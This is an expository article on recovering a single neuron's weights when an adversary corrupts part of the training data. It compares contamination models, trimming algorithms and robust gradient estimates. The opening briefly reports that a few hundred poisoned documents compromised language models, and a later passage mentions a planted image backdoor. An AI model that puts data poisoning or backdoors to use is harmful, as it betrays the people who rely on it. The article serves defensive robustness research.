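# Learning a single neuron from adversarially corrupted data: convergence guarantees and their limits

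## One neuron, a squared loss and an adversary who edits the data

Robust statistics studies estimates that stay near the truth when part of the data is wrong. The single artificial neuron is a small but demanding test case. It is a function that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Training examples are drawn from a neuron with unknown weights, an adversary rewrites a fraction ε of the examples, and a learning algorithm has to recover the weights from the edited data. The standard algorithm, gradient descent, starts from a guess and repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the average error. Without protection, it can fail if the adversary edits even one example. Since 2015, researchers have proved that modified versions succeed, each under its own conditions, and others have proved limits on how well any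 version can do.

Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, counts curators' mistakes and imperfectly fitting models among the causes of bad data, along with deliberate poisoning. Poisoning is a practical concern because a small number of poisoned documents can be enough. In the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 such documents compromised language models with both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

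### The neuron and its gradient

A training example consists of a covariate x, which is a vector of d numbers, and a label y. In a clean example the two obey

y = σ(w*·x) + ξ,

where w* is the true weight vector, w*·x is the sum of the products of weights and inputs, σ is the fixed curve (the activation) and ξ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation ν. Rathnashyam and Gittens (2024), in *Iterative Thresholding for Non-Linear Learning in the Strong ǫ-Contamination Model*, use exactly this model with Gaussian noise. Statisticians call it a single-index model, since the label depends on x only through the one number w*·x. Under that name Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, study it for activations that may fall as well as rise. In both papers the learner knows σ and lacks only w*.

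A linear neuron has σ(z) = z, so learning it is ordinary linear regression. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), returns zero for every negative input, while the leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant, such as 0.1.

To fit w, the learner minimises the squared loss, half the average of (σ(w·x) − y)² over the N training examples. (Some authors leave out the half, which only doubles the gradient.) The gradient of this loss is the average over the examples of

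(σ(w·x) − y) · σ′(w·x) · x,

and one step of gradient descent replaces w by w − η · gradient, with η the step size. Each example thus contributes a product of its residual, the slope of the activation and its covariate. An adversary who writes the label controls the residual, and one who also writes the covariate controls everything in the product except σ and the current w.

The four activations differ in their slopes. A linear neuron always has slope 1. A sigmoid has slope 0.25 at z = 0 but only about 0.0066 at z = ±5, so a clean example with z far from 0 hardly moves the weights even when its residual is large. A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, so those examples contribute nothing. Theorems on curved activations therefore use two constants, the smallest slope γ over the inputs that occur and the largest slope L. For a sigmoid with inputs between −5 and 5, γ is about 0.0066 and L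 is 0.25. If the inputs are unbounded, the sigmoid has no positive γ, but the leaky ReLU keeps the same γ.

### What the adversary sees and what it may change

Under strong ε-contamination, N clean examples are drawn, and an adversary inspects all of them before replacing up to εN with examples whose covariates and labels are arbitrary. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) describes this adversary as also knowing the true model and the algorithm. The learner receives the resulting N examples without being told which were replaced. The fraction ε must be below one half, because above that the replacements could outnumber the clean examples and pass for them.

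Peter Huber's 1964 model is milder. Each example comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a distribution that the adversary chose before any data were drawn. The planted examples are independent of one another, and their number is random. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, it averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. Kamath also notes that a Huber adversary can only add examples, whereas a strong adversary can also remove clean ones. Removal matters in regression because clean examples whose covariates have large components in some direction carry most of the information about the weights in that direction.

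An intermediate model, between Huber's and the strong model, lets the adversary shift the clean distribution by ε in total variation distance, which means moving probability ε from anywhere to anywhere. The adversary still acts without seeing the sample, but it can both add and remove probability mass. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this model strictly stronger than Huber's. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) traces the progression from Huber's model through total variation to the strong model, which dates from 2016.

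Label corruption restricts the adversary in a different way. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, define an adversary that inspects the whole sample and changes εN labels but cannot change the covariates.

| Model | What the adversary sees | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ε-contamination | all N clean examples | covariates and labels of up to εN examples |
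| Total variation | the clean distribution only | adds and removes, up to probability ε |
| Huber contamination | the clean distribution only | adds examples, εN on average |
| Label corruption | all N clean examples | labels of up to εN examples |

Strong contamination covers every other model in the table, apart from the random fluctuation in the number of corrupted examples. Neither Huber contamination nor label corruption covers the other, because a Huber adversary can plant a covariate a thousand times longer than any clean one, while a label adversary can look at the data before it acts. A theorem about one therefore implies nothing directly about the other. It also helps to check each paper's formal definition, since the name it uses for its model may not match. Rathnashyam and Gittens introduce their linear result as one for the Huber model, but their formal definition lets the adversary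 inspect all examples and modify εN of them, which is strong contamination.

In principle, a learner can offset the advantage an adversary gains from seeing the data by collecting more of it. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that an algorithm that withstands a blind adversary also withstands the version of that adversary that sees the data, if the learner collects a larger sample and runs the algorithm on a random part of it. Their bound on the larger sample grows as n⁴, where n is the sample size the original algorithm needs, so n = 1,000 becomes 10¹² before any constants or logarithms. They also cite a testing problem that takes n examples against a blind adversary and about n^(4/3) against one that sees the data, so some increase in sample size is unavoidable. The theorem also relates each adversary only to its own blind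 version. For strong contamination, that version is the total variation model, so the result does not extend a guarantee against Huber's adversary to the strong adversary.

### One bad label

Suppose a linear neuron has a single weight with true value w* = 2. Nine of ten examples are clean and have x = 1, y = 2. The adversary changes the tenth to x = 1, y = −998. Since every x equals 1, least squares estimates the weight as the average label, (18 − 998)/10 = −98.

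Gradient descent also reaches w = −98. Starting from w = 0 with step size 1, the nine clean examples contribute −1.8 to the gradient and the corrupted one contributes +99.8. The sum is 98, so the first step lands on w = −98 and the method stays there. Without the corruption, the first step would have landed on 2. The adversary can move the answer to any value v by setting the tenth example's label to 10v − 18.

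The wrong weight w = −98 fits the training data better than the true weight w = 2, because the training data include the adversary's example. The average squared error over the ten examples is 90,000 at w = −98 and 100,000 at w = 2. The theorems therefore measure success by the estimation error ‖w − w*‖, the distance between the learned and true weight vectors, rather than by the training loss. Diakonikolas and Kane make the same distinction between robust learning, which aims to fit only the uncorrupted data, and agnostic learning, an older framework in which the learner has to fit all the data.

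In this example the corrupted point stands out. At w = −98 its residual has magnitude 900, against 100 for each clean point. Trimming exploits this gap by dropping the examples with the largest current loss before each update. An adversary who may edit covariates can avoid this. Let the tenth example be x = 100, y = −200. Least squares now returns w = −1.996, nearly the true weight with its sign reversed. The corrupted example has the smallest residual of the ten, about 0.36 against about 4 for each clean example, so trimming at this w would drop clean examples first. Regression texts call such a point a leverage point. Leverage points are the main reason results for label corruption do not carry over to strong contamination without extra work.

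The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of corrupted examples that can make its estimate arbitrarily wrong. For least squares it is 1/N, because one corrupted example is enough however large the sample. For the median it is about one half. In the first example above, the median label stays at 2 whatever value the adversary gives the tenth label. When there are many weights to estimate, the breakdown point can fall as the dimension d grows. Rathnashyam and Gittens claim that the breakdown point of their algorithms does not shrink with d, and they contrast this with an earlier method whose breakdown point falls as 1/√d, which is 1% at d = 10,000. Their claim needs qualifying because their error bound for the linear neuron grows with B, a limit on the size of the corrupted covariates, and is not finite without such a limit.

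A high breakdown point is a weak promise by itself. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero never breaks down.

### Eigenvalues and the speed of clean gradient descent

Even on uncorrupted data, gradient descent can be slow, depending on how the covariates are distributed. Consider a linear neuron with no noise and enough examples that we can replace averages with expectations. Let Σ = E[xxᵀ] be the second-moment matrix, whose (j, k) entry is the average of xⱼxₖ. When the covariates have mean zero, Σ is their covariance matrix. The loss is then ½(w − w*)ᵀΣ(w − w*) and its gradient is Σ(w − w*), so a step of size η multiplies the error w − w* by the matrix I − ηΣ.

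Because Σ is symmetric, it has d perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it stretches without turning. The stretch factor λᵢ, called the eigenvalue, equals the average squared size of the covariates along direction i. Each step multiplies the error along that direction by 1 − ηλᵢ, independently of the other directions, and *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) gives the resulting condition for convergence, |1 − ηλᵢ| < 1 for every i. The step size must therefore be below 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue, and the smallest eigenvalue, λmin, then determines how long convergence takes.

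Suppose that λmax = 100 and λmin = 1. A step size of 0.03 exceeds the cap, so the error along the top eigenvector doubles and changes sign at each step. A step size of 1/λmax = 0.01 removes that error in a single step, which *Eigen-componentwise convergence of SGD on quadratic programming* (2024) gives as part of the reason this choice is popular. But 99% of the error along the bottom eigenvector survives each step, and reducing it a thousandfold takes 688 steps. The best fixed step size, 2/(λmax + λmin), cuts this to 346.

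The condition number κ = λmax/λmin measures how hard the problem is. With step size 1/λmax and starting from w = 0, about κ · log(‖w*‖/τ) steps reduce the error to a target τ. When κ = 1, one step is enough. A learner who knows Σ can always reach κ = 1 by rescaling the covariates, but an adversary who edits covariates also distorts any naive estimate of Σ. Awasthi and colleagues therefore require Σ to be known when the adversary can edit covariates, but not when it can edit only labels.

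The same holds for a sigmoid neuron close to w*, except that E[σ′(w*·x)² xxᵀ] replaces Σ. This replacement follows from Das and colleagues' formula for the curvature of the expected loss. The new matrix has eigenvalues between γ²λmin and L²λmax, so the condition number can grow by a factor of up to (L/γ)². That factor is about 1,400 for sigmoid inputs between −5 and 5.

Corruption can affect both ends of the spectrum. At the top, a planted covariate can make a step size that worked on the clean data too large. In the ten-example dataset whose tenth example has x = 100, the average of x² is 1,000.9 instead of the clean value of 1. A step size of 1, which was ideal for the clean data, now multiplies the signed distance to the least-squares solution by about −1,000 at every step.

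Small eigenvalues of Σ amplify any bias the adversary introduces. Suppose the corrupted examples add a constant vector b to every gradient. Gradient descent then stops where Σ(w − w*) = −b, and if b points along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, λmin, the estimation error is ‖b‖/λmin. A bias of size 0.1 therefore displaces the weights by 0.1 when λmin = 1 and by 10 when λmin = 0.01. This is why κ or 1/λmin can reasonably appear in the final error of a theorem about corrupted data, though with clean, noiseless data it would affect only the number of steps.

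### Covariates with thin tails

Nearly every theorem in this area restricts the clean covariates, and the usual restriction is that they are sub-Gaussian: in every direction their tails fall at least as fast as those of a Gaussian. Rathnashyam and Gittens put it as a bound on an exponential average. For every unit vector v and every real number t,

E[exp(t v·x)] ≤ exp(t²‖Γ‖/2),

where Γ is a fixed matrix, the sub-Gaussian proxy, and ‖Γ‖ its largest eigenvalue. If ‖Γ‖ = 1, the probability that v·x exceeds 5 is below 4 in a million. Gaussian vectors with mean zero qualify, as does any bounded distribution with mean zero. Distributions with power-law tails do not.

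The assumption protects against deletion. A strong adversary can remove the εN most extreme clean examples, and an algorithm that discards suspicious points may remove good ones by mistake. With thin tails, neither does much harm. Deleting the largest 5% of draws from a standard Gaussian moves the mean by 0.11, and deleting the largest 1% moves it by 0.027. If we know only that a distribution has variance 1, the same deletions can move the mean by 0.23 and 0.10. Rathnashyam and Gittens describe this stability as a property of "any subset" of the sample, which cannot be right as written, because the subset of the largest draws has a very different mean. Kamath gives the accurate version for Gaussian data: every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − γ′ of a large enough sample has a mean within order γ′√log(1/γ′) of the true one.

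The restriction never binds the adversary. Corrupted covariates can follow any pattern, unless a theorem adds a separate bound on their size.

### How to read a guarantee

A convergence guarantee for learning a neuron from corrupted data specifies the final error, the fraction ε of corrupted data it tolerates, the sample size, the number of iterations and the assumptions. For example, the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues for linear regression assumes label corruption, Gaussian noise, and sub-Gaussian covariates with Σ equal to the identity matrix. Given a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², their algorithm stops after at most order 1/(min(1, ν²)ε²) iterations and, with probability 1 − δ, returns a weight vector whose estimation error is of order νε log(1/ε).

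With d = 100, ν = 1 and ε = 0.05, every hidden constant set to 1 and the δ term omitted, this comes to 40,000 examples, 400 iterations and an error of 0.15. But "of order" allows any fixed multiplier, and a multiplier of 10 would raise the error to 1.5, which may be as large as the weights themselves. The paper also requires ε to be below "a sufficiently small constant" that it does not name, so we cannot tell from the theorem alone whether 5% is small enough.

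The final error usually has three parts: the target accuracy τ, which more iterations reduce; ordinary sampling error, which more examples reduce; and what Kamath calls the cost of contamination. For mean estimation under strong contamination, Diakonikolas and Kane note that no method can make the error vanish, however large the sample. The median of Gaussian data with standard deviation 1, for example, has error of order 1/√N + ε. At ε = 0.05 and N = 10,000, the terms are 0.01 and 0.05, so a hundred times more data would reduce the total only from 0.06 to 0.051.

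If all the error due to contamination is proportional to ν, the theorem guarantees recovery up to τ when the clean labels have no noise, whatever the adversary does within its budget. If part of that error doesn't depend on ν, it remains in the bound even with noiseless labels. The bound also depends on how distance is measured. When Awasthi and colleagues allow a general Σ under label corruption, they bound ‖Σ^(1/2)(w − w*)‖, which is the typical error in predicting a clean linear response and gives little weight to errors along directions where the covariates are small. Converting this to a bound on the plain distance may require dividing by √λmin, so with λmin = 0.01 a bound of 0.1 becomes 1.

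## Discarding the largest errors in linear regression, 2015 to 2022

Trimming dates back to the original 1805 account of least squares, in which Adrien-Marie Legendre advised readers to reject any equation whose error looked "too large to be admissible" and to work out the unknowns from the others. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015) quoted him at the start of *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* and believed theirs was the first rigorous analysis of the technique for finite samples.

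Statisticians had already studied an ideal version of the trimming loop, called least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984. It chooses the weights and a subset of (1−ε)N examples together to minimise the total squared error on the subset. Yang, Lozano and Aravkin (2017) point out in *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis* that trimming can reach a breakdown point of nearly one half, whereas a single gross error can still ruin a fit that minimises absolute errors. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, however, there are about 10⁸⁵ subsets to compare, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the best one in general, so the trimming loop serves as a substitute that takes less computation.

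### The loop

Starting from some weight vector w, each round has three steps:

1. Compute the loss of all N examples at the current w.
2. Keep the (1−ε)N examples with the smallest losses.
3. Update w using only the kept examples, then go back to step 1.

An example that the loop discards in one round can return in the next, because step 1 always covers the whole dataset.

The update can be a full refit, which solves the least-squares problem on the kept examples, or a single gradient step. A refit takes about Nd² + d³ operations and a gradient step about Nd, so with N = 10,000 and d = 100 the refit takes about a hundred times as many. The refit makes more progress per round, and it is unaffected by the condition number κ because rescaling the covariates by any invertible matrix leaves the fitted values, the losses and the kept set unchanged. Gradient descent converges more slowly as κ grows,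 as it does on clean data.

Suppose nine clean examples have x = 1 and y = 2, so w* = 2, and the adversary has set a tenth to x = 1, y = −1.9. Let ε = 0.1, start at w = 0 with step size 0.1, and use the squared residual as the loss, without the factor of one half. In the first step, each clean example has loss 4 and the corrupted one has loss 3.61, so the loop discards a clean example and keeps the corrupted one. The gradient over the nine kept examples is 2(8 · (−2) + 1.9)/9 = −3.13, which moves w to about 0.31.

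At w = 0.31, each clean example has a loss of 2.85 and the corrupted example has a loss of 4.90, so the loop now drops the corrupted example. From then on, the distance between w and 2 shrinks by a fifth at every step. The corrupted example therefore stays excluded, and the distance falls below 0.001 after 34 more steps. A full refit would have reached w = 1.57 in the first round and exactly 2 in the second.

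The adversary does the most damage with corruptions of moderate size, because larger ones are easier to detect. At w = 0, a label of −998 has a loss of almost a million, so the loop would have discarded it immediately. Bhatia and colleagues saw the same effect in their simulations, where recovery improved as they made the corruptions larger.

### The inequality behind the proofs

Fix the current w and write ℓᵢ for the loss of example i. Let S be the kept set and G the set of clean examples, and suppose the adversary has used its whole budget, so that both contain (1−ε)N examples. No set of that size has a smaller total loss than S. In particular,

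Σ ℓᵢ over S ≤ Σ ℓᵢ over G.

The clean examples that the loop kept appear on both sides. Subtracting them leaves

Σ ℓᵢ over kept corrupted examples ≤ Σ ℓᵢ over discarded clean examples.

The two sums have the same number of terms because keeping a corrupted example means discarding a clean one. In the worked example, the inequality is 3.61 ≤ 4.

This argument holds for any activation, loss function or corruption the adversary chooses. It also holds if the learner discards more than εN examples. If the learner discards fewer, some corrupted examples must remain whatever their losses, and the argument fails. Every algorithm in this family therefore needs an upper bound on ε as an input.

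To see what the inequality is good for, take a linear neuron with noiseless labels and an adversary who changes labels only. Let bᵢ be the amount it added to label i, and let e = ‖w − w*‖ be the current error. Two numbers describe the covariates:

- H is the largest value that Σ(v·xᵢ)²/N can take over any εN examples and any unit vector v.
- h is the smallest value of the same sum over any (1−ε)N examples and any v.

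The residual of a discarded clean example is (w − w*)·xᵢ, so the discarded clean losses add up to at most N·H·e². By the inequality, the kept corrupted losses do too. Their residuals are (w − w*)·xᵢ − bᵢ, and the triangle inequality then gives

q ≤ 2√H · e, where q² = Σ bᵢ²/N over the kept corrupted examples.

The corruption that survives trimming is at most proportional to the current error. In the worked example, where every x is 1, a false label survives only if it is off by at most twice the error. The label −1.9 is off by 3.9, so it can survive when the error is 2 but not when the error is 1.69.

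A full refit on the kept examples then has an error of at most √H · q/h. Putting the two bounds together,

new error ≤ (2H/h) · old error.

For a large sample of Gaussian covariates with Σ = I and ε = 0.05, direct calculation gives H ≈ 0.28 and h ≈ 0.72, so each round removes at least 22% of the error. At ε = 0.01, each round removes at least 81%.

### TORRENT: exact recovery from noiseless labels

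Bhatia and colleagues call their algorithm TORRENT. One version uses full refits, another uses gradient steps, and a hybrid takes gradient steps while the set of kept points is still changing a lot, then switches to full refits once the set has settled. Their guarantees assume label corruption.

For full refits, their proof follows the argument above, except that it uses a quadratic inequality and gives the factor (1+√2)H/h, which is slightly worse than 2H/h. If this factor is below 1 and the clean labels have no noise, the error shrinks by a constant factor in every round (linear convergence) and the weights converge to w*.

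For Gaussian covariates, the theorem allows a corrupted fraction ε below 1/65, or about 1.5%. The proof as written reaches only 1/190, about 0.5%, and ends with a remark that finer tail bounds, which it does not work out, would give 1/65. Both figures look pessimistic, because when H and h are calculated directly for a very large Gaussian sample, the condition (1+√2)H/h < 1 holds for ε up to about 5.4%.

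The simulations tolerated much more corruption, but Bhatia and colleagues chose the corrupted labels at random and changed them by random amounts. Under these conditions, a variant of TORRENT for weight vectors with few nonzero entries recovered w* with 70% of the labels corrupted. This figure is not evidence about worst-case tolerance, because a footnote in the paper shows that no algorithm can do the same against an adversary who sees the data. Such an adversary can corrupt half the labels so that a second weight vector fits as well as the true one.

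The number of rounds grows with log(‖b‖/(√N τ)), where b lists all the label changes and τ is the target accuracy. If N = 1,000, 15 labels are each off by a million, and τ = 0.001, the theorem requires about 186 rounds. Rathnashyam and Gittens correctly object that the adversary can make ‖b‖ as large as it likes, but the dependence on ‖b‖ is only logarithmic. It arises because TORRENT makes its first update on all N examples. Trimming once at w = 0 before the first fit would cap the remaining corruption at 2√H‖w*‖, however large the label changes are.

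The theorem for gradient steps covers little beyond nearly spherical covariates. One of its conditions is that 1 − a/A be at most 1/4, where a and A are the smallest and largest eigenvalues that the second-moment matrix of any (1−ε)N examples can have. Since a/A cannot be much above 1/κ, κ must be at most about 4/3. Bhatia and colleagues write that sub-Gaussian covariates satisfy their assumptions, and their proof requires a sample that grows with κ². But more data cannot bring a/A up to 3/4 when the true κ is 2.

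### Noisy labels and an error that does not shrink with ε

Real labels are noisy, and noise makes the early guarantees much weaker. For full refits, Bhatia and colleagues bound the final error by τ + C‖ξ‖/√N, where ξ is the vector of all N noise terms. The norm ‖ξ‖ is about ν√N, so the second term is about Cν no matter how small ε is.

The error bound remains even when no data are corrupted. With Σ = I, the proof gives a C of at least 4 + 2√2, about 6.8, leaving out a further factor for noise that accumulates from round to round. For d = 100, N = 10,000, ν = 1 and no adversary, the error bound is therefore at least 6.8, while ordinary least squares has an error of about 0.1.

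The proof overestimates the effect of noise in two ways. Independent noise terms largely cancel when a fit averages them against the covariates, but the length of ξ does not reflect this cancellation. Trimming can also wrongly discard only about εN clean examples, whereas ‖ξ‖ includes the noise in all N. The condition on the data is also stricter with noise, because 4√(H/h) must be below 1, which for a large Gaussian sample limits ε to about 0.6%. Bhatia and colleagues describe the conditions with and without noise as similar, but by this calculation the tolerated fraction differs by a factor of more than eight.

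Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, arrived at the same order of error by tracking the weight vector itself. They too allow errors in labels only. They assume that every large enough subset of the examples has a well-conditioned second-moment matrix, that N is at least of order d log d, and that the learner keeps fewer examples than there are clean ones. One round then satisfies

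new error ≤ ρ · old error + c₁√ρ · ν + sampling error,

with ρ ≤ 1/2 when the adversary writes arbitrary labels. Setting ρ = 1/2 and repeating, the noise contribution settles at about 1.4c₁ν.

The noise term loses its dependence on ε between the lemma and the theorem. The lemma has a factor ρ that shrinks as fewer corrupted examples survive trimming, and the theorem replaces it with the constant 1/2. If the theorem had kept ρ, the noise term for Gaussian covariates would have shrunk roughly like ν√(ε log(1/ε)). Shen and Sanghavi write in their abstract that the process "recovers the ground truth", but this holds only up to the noise term, as they acknowledge beneath the theorem. They add that the loop is inconsistent, meaning that its error stays positive even with unlimited data. No algorithm can avoid some leftover error against an adversary who rewrites a fixed fraction of the labels,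 so the open question was how large that error had to be.

Their approach does describe weaker adversaries in more detail. If the bad labels are random, the losses on clean examples shrink as the weights improve, while those on bad examples do not, so fewer bad examples survive each round and ρ falls. Convergence then speeds up until the error is about the size of the noise. They also prove a one-round bound for nonlinear activations whose slope stays between two positive constants everywhere, which includes the leaky ReLU but not the sigmoid or the ReLU.

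Shen and Sanghavi also tried the loop on neural networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they gave 40% of the images wrong labels and found that early in training the network was more accurate on the correctly labelled images than on the others. They saw the same pattern in an image generator trained on handwritten digits with 30% clothing pictures mixed in, and in a classifier whose training data included 250 watermarked images planted as a backdoor. Retraining on the low-loss images beat the best published results for random label errors at the time. These experiments do not test the theorem, because it treats the features as fixed and a network learns its own.

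### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Awasthi and colleagues closed most of the gap in 2022 with nearly the same algorithm. They rank examples by likelihood, the probability (or density) that the model assigns to the observed label. For a linear neuron with Gaussian noise, a higher likelihood means a smaller squared residual, so the ranking is the familiar one. Their version has four parts:

1. Discard the εN examples whose labels are largest in absolute value, and start at w = 0.
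2. Of the rest, keep the (1−2ε)N examples with the highest likelihood. (The accompanying text has (1−ε)N.)
3. Refit w fully on the kept examples.
4. Repeat until a refit lowers the average negative log-likelihood by less than a threshold, ε² for Gaussian noise.

Under label corruption, their error is of order νε log(1/ε), which is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest error that any method can guarantee. With ν = 1 and hidden constants set to 1, the error is about 0.046 at ε = 0.01 and 0.007 at ε = 0.001. The earlier bounds are of order 1 in both cases.

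The proof concerns only the point where the loop stops. The first step is to show that the slope of the average log-likelihood towards w* is small there. If the slope is Δ and the curvature is at most C, moving towards w* would improve the average log-likelihood by Δ²/(4C). The loop would have continued if this improvement exceeded the threshold of ε², so with C = 1/ν², the slope is at most 2ε/ν.

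The remaining step is to show that a point with such a small slope lies near w*. Let r be its distance from w*. The slope, multiplied by ν², is the sum of contributions from the clean and corrupted examples that were kept. The clean examples pull towards w* with strength about r², minus a noise term of order νε log(1/ε) · r. The noise term is this small because thin tails limit how much the choice of clean examples can shift an average.

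The corrupted ones can pull the other way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their pull is at most the product of two square roots:

- The first is the root of their summed squared residuals, divided by N. The trimming inequality replaces these with the residuals of discarded clean examples, which gives order (ν + r)√(ε log(1/ε)).
- The second is the root of the summed squares of (w − w*)·xᵢ, again divided by N. A label adversary leaves the covariates alone, so thin tails give order r√(ε log(1/ε)).

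Their product has order ε log(1/ε) · (νr + r²). At the stopping point the two pulls nearly balance, so r² is at most of this order. Dividing by r bounds r by a term of order ε log(1/ε) · (ν + r). Since ε is small, the r on the right can be absorbed into the left side, so r is at most of order νε log(1/ε). The improvement over 2015 comes from counting only the noise in the few clean examples that trimming discards, whereas Bhatia and colleagues counted all the noise.

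### When the adversary also edits the covariates

The trimming inequality still holds if the adversary can corrupt the covariates, but it is no longer enough. Suppose the nine clean examples again have x = 1, y = 2, and the tenth has x = 100, y = 0. At w = 0 the corrupted example has zero loss, so the loop keeps it and discards a clean one. A full refit on the remaining nine gives w = 16/10,008 ≈ 0.0016. The corrupted residual is then 0.16 and each clean residual is about 2, so the loop discards a clean example again, and w stays near zero however long the loop runs.

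TORRENT with full refits is even more vulnerable, because its first fit uses all ten examples. The adversary picks any number v and plants x = 100, y = 100v. The first fit lands close to v, where the planted example fits better than the clean ones, so every later fit keeps it and stays close to v. One corrupted example can thus make the answer arbitrarily wrong, so this version lacks the high breakdown point of least trimmed squares, the problem it is meant to solve. Solving that problem exactly would return 2, since the nine clean examples fit perfectly at that weight.

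Yang and colleagues prove error bounds for any point at which this kind of alternation can settle, including for a version that favours sparse weight vectors. Their result for linear regression requires every covariate to be Gaussian, in bad examples as well as good ones, so it does not cover planted points of this kind.

Awasthi and colleagues handle edited covariates before trimming. With Σ known, they multiply each covariate by Σ^(−1/2), which gives the clean ones identity covariance. They then run a filter designed for robust mean estimation, which downweights points until no direction has an unusually large second moment. In the ten-example dataset, the planted x = 100 accounts for nearly all of the average of x², so it is easy to detect.

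The filter restores the one step of the proof that fails when the adversary edits covariates. After filtering, the second moment in any direction is at most about 1 + ε log(1/ε). The clean examples contribute at least 1 − ε log(1/ε), up to constants, so the corrupted ones can contribute only order ε log(1/ε). The second square root in the proof is then as small as before, and the final error is of order νε log(1/ε). Awasthi and colleagues credit the idea of filtering first to Pensia, Jog and Loh, whose 2020 analysis of the same algorithm for linear regression implied only an error of order ν√ε. At ε = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the 2020 bound is 0.01ν and the new bound is about 0.0009ν.

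### How long trimmed maximum likelihood takes

In 2024, Rathnashyam and Gittens proved that gradient steps need only logarithmically many rounds. They give three different running times for the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues: polylog(N, d)/ε² in their abstract, (Nd² + d³)/(νε²) in a table, and (Nd² + d³)/ε² in their text.

In the original proof, the average negative log-likelihood starts at order max(1, 1/ν²) if ‖w*‖ is at most a constant, and it cannot fall below zero. Each round except the last lowers it by at least ε², so the number of rounds is at most of order 1/(min(1, ν²)ε²), as the theorem states. Each round requires one full refit, which takes about Nd² + d³ operations. The running-time formula in the text of Rathnashyam and Gittens is therefore right when ν is at least 1. The formula in their table would be right for small noise if ν were the variance, as defined in the caption,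 but in the table's error column ν is a standard deviation. The formula in the abstract cannot be right, because reading the data alone takes Nd operations.

With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the correct bound on the number of rounds is on the order of a million, while the table implies 100,000 and the text implies 10,000. The bound also grows without limit as the noise goes to zero, even though TORRENT provably converges fast in that case. This happens because the bound is derived by assuming that each round makes only the minimum progress needed to keep the loop running.

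### Counts, yes-or-no labels and other models

The same algorithm works for generalized linear models, in which the label has another distribution whose mean is a fixed function of w·x. The table gives the bounds of Awasthi and colleagues under label corruption, evaluated at ε = 0.01 with all hidden constants set to 1. With the filter, the same error bounds also hold for corrupted covariates if the learner knows Σ.

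| Labels | Mean label | Error, up to constants | At ε = 0.01 | Rounds, at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | w·x | νε log(1/ε) | 0.046 (ν = 1) | 1/(min(1, ν²)ε²) |
| Counts (Poisson) | exp(w·x) | ε exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.085 | dN/ε² |
| Successes in m trials (binomial) | m/(1 + e^(−w·x)) | ε√(log(m/ε) log(1/ε)/m) | 0.046 (m = 1), 0.0065 (m = 100) | m²/ε² |
| General class | a curve with slope between two positive constants | ε log(1/ε) | 0.046 | log(1/ε)/ε² |

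The Poisson entry is uncertain because the theorem in the main text has exp(√log(1/ε)), but the appendix proves the bound with an unspecified constant multiplying the square root. If that constant were 2, the figure at ε = 0.01 would be 0.73 instead of 0.085.

For the general class, Awasthi and colleagues also require that no label value have an extremely high density. Otherwise the adversary could give its examples exactly that label, and the loop would never discard them because they would always look likely.

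With m = 1 the binomial model is logistic regression, where each label is 0 or 1 and has mean σ(w·x), with σ the sigmoid. The result for this model comes close to a guarantee for a sigmoid neuron, but it does not carry over to one trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. The gradient of the negative log-likelihood is (σ(w·x) − y)x, without the factor σ′(w·x) that appears in the gradient of the squared loss. Under the logistic loss, an example on the flat part of the sigmoid can therefore still produce a large gradient when its label is wrong.

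## Replacing the average gradient with a robust estimate, 2018 to 2020

Trimming ranks examples by their loss, so an adversary who edits covariates can defeat it with an example that has a small loss but a large gradient. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, and Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, independently proposed examining the gradients instead. Gradient descent updates the weights using the average of the examples' gradients, and an adversary who changes the labels, covariates or both in εN examples controls only εN of those gradients. The learner can therefore keep gradient descent and replace the average with an estimate of the mean that resists outliers.

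This works on the ten-example dataset where trimming got stuck near zero. Nine examples have x = 1, y = 2, and the planted one has x = 100, y = 0, so its gradient is 10,000w. With the median gradient and a step size of 1, the learner reaches the correct answer in one step. At w = 0, the nine clean gradients are −2 and the planted one is 0, so the median is −2 and the step moves w to 2. At w = 2, the clean gradients are 0 and the planted one is 20,000, so the median is 0 and w stays at 2.

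### Finding outliers through the variance

Medians work less well in high dimensions. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can leave an error of order ε√d, and so can discarding vectors unusually far from the centre. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why discarding distant vectors fails, using Gaussian vectors with covariance I. A typical clean vector is about √d from the mean, so the adversary can put all its outliers at that distance in one direction without making any single one look unusual. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this moves the average by 0.05 · 100 = 5.

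Such a shift also increases the variance. To move the average by δ in some direction, the outliers must lie on average δ/ε from the true mean in that direction, which adds at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. In the example, δ²/ε is 500, compared with a clean variance of 1. Outliers scattered in random directions would be harder to find, but the learner can leave them in because they would largely cancel in the average.

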